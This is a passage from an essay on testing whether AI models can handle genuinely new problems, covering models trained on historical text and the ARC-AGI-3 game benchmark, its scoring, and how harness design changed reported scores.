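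In April, the team was training a model at about the level of GPT-3 and hoped to release it in the summer of 2026. It also thought it could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model as capable as the original ChatGPT. Other groups' models trained on old text include Ranke-4B and Machina Mirabilis. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a far harder test: whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

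### Games without instructions

A newly invented game can also present a model with something new. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, describes a collection of such games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work them out by trying things. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and relied on basic ideas, such as objects persisting and colliding. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

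The designers also tried to make each game different from the others. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined.

The score depends on how many moves the player needs. If a typical successful person completes a level in *h* moves and the model takes *a* moves, the model's score is

level score = (h / a)²

with a limit on the credit for beating the human figure. A model that takes 20 moves where a person takes 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last is worth five fifteenths. A model that matched people on the first level of every such game and then got stuck would score 6.7%. When the foundation released the games in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

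The foundation says that people can solve all of the games, by which it means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that an average human tester would score 48% on the 25 public games. This is partly due to the square in the formula, which gives only 51% to someone who finishes every level but uses 40% more moves than the standard.

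### Giving the pupil her memory back

A model can't play a game without a harness, the software that sends it each picture and carries out its moves. A harness can contain a lot of human skill. The foundation had researchers build harnesses around three of the public games and then tried them on others. In a version of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without one of these harnesses and 97.1% with it, but in another game it scored 0.0% both times. The designers' strategies helped only where they happened to fit, much as Hans the horse could give the right sum only when his questioner knew it.

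The foundation therefore ran its official tests with a minimal setup. In July, OpenAI pointed out that this setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving it only its earlier moves and some brief notes. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the setup also dropped the oldest part. This made the test something like Patel's saxophone lesson, with a new pupil at every move reading the last pupil's notes.

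When OpenAI kept the model's reasoning between moves and had it summarise long histories instead of cutting them off, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model also produced about a sixth as many tokens, since it no longer had to work out the game again before each move. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but it added no hints about the games, and it uses the same settings in its own products.

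In September, GPT-6 Astra played a set of private games under both arrangements. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each amount of reasoning that a user can request. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
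|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored higher in the adapter with no reasoning than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. It also criticises the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison uses Astra's Standard score of 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over 7.8%.

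TNW's headline gives the harness too much credit for the higher score. The adapter preserves Astra's own reasoning and adds no knowledge of the game, so removing it only takes away the model's memory. Nobody would test whether a person can learn a game by making her forget her plans after every move. The adapter is therefore the fairer test for comparing Astra with people, while the Standard harness is better for comparing it with other companies' models because it treats them all alike. The adapter saves and condenses the model's work, so the warning reported in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, that the record scores depend on "heavy prompt optimization", describes it poorly.

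Astra also needed little trial and error. Running in the adapter at maximum reasoning, it used fewer moves than the human standard on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing many more moves than people even after they learned to finish the games. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers less than $20 a game.

Even in the Standard harness, Astra wrote dense notes in a shorthand it invented for the objects, controls and plans in each game, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". This is evidence for the commenter's claim that a model with frozen weights can write notes in a form it can use later. The games are a much easier case than linear algebra, though, because the notes describe positions and simple rules, and the designers meant people to finish each game in about 20 minutes.

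It is harder to tell whether Astra's training already contained this skill. The private games were new to it, but OpenAI could have trained it on thousands of invented games that resembled the 25 public ones. The foundation suspects something similar happened with its earlier puzzles, which represented colours as numbers. Google's Gemini 3 referred to the correct colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had not explained the code. Practice on similar games would have taught Astra how to approach such games before the test, though it still had to discover each private game's rules rather than recall them.

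A game from another source would partly check this. OpenAI mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. But that game is a sequel, so Sol had probably trained on plenty of advice about the original. A better test would use several kinds of game that look nothing like the public ones, and compare the model with people who had never played them. To test Byrnes's prediction as well, at least one of the games would need to take a person months to master, with each new idea depending on the ones before it.
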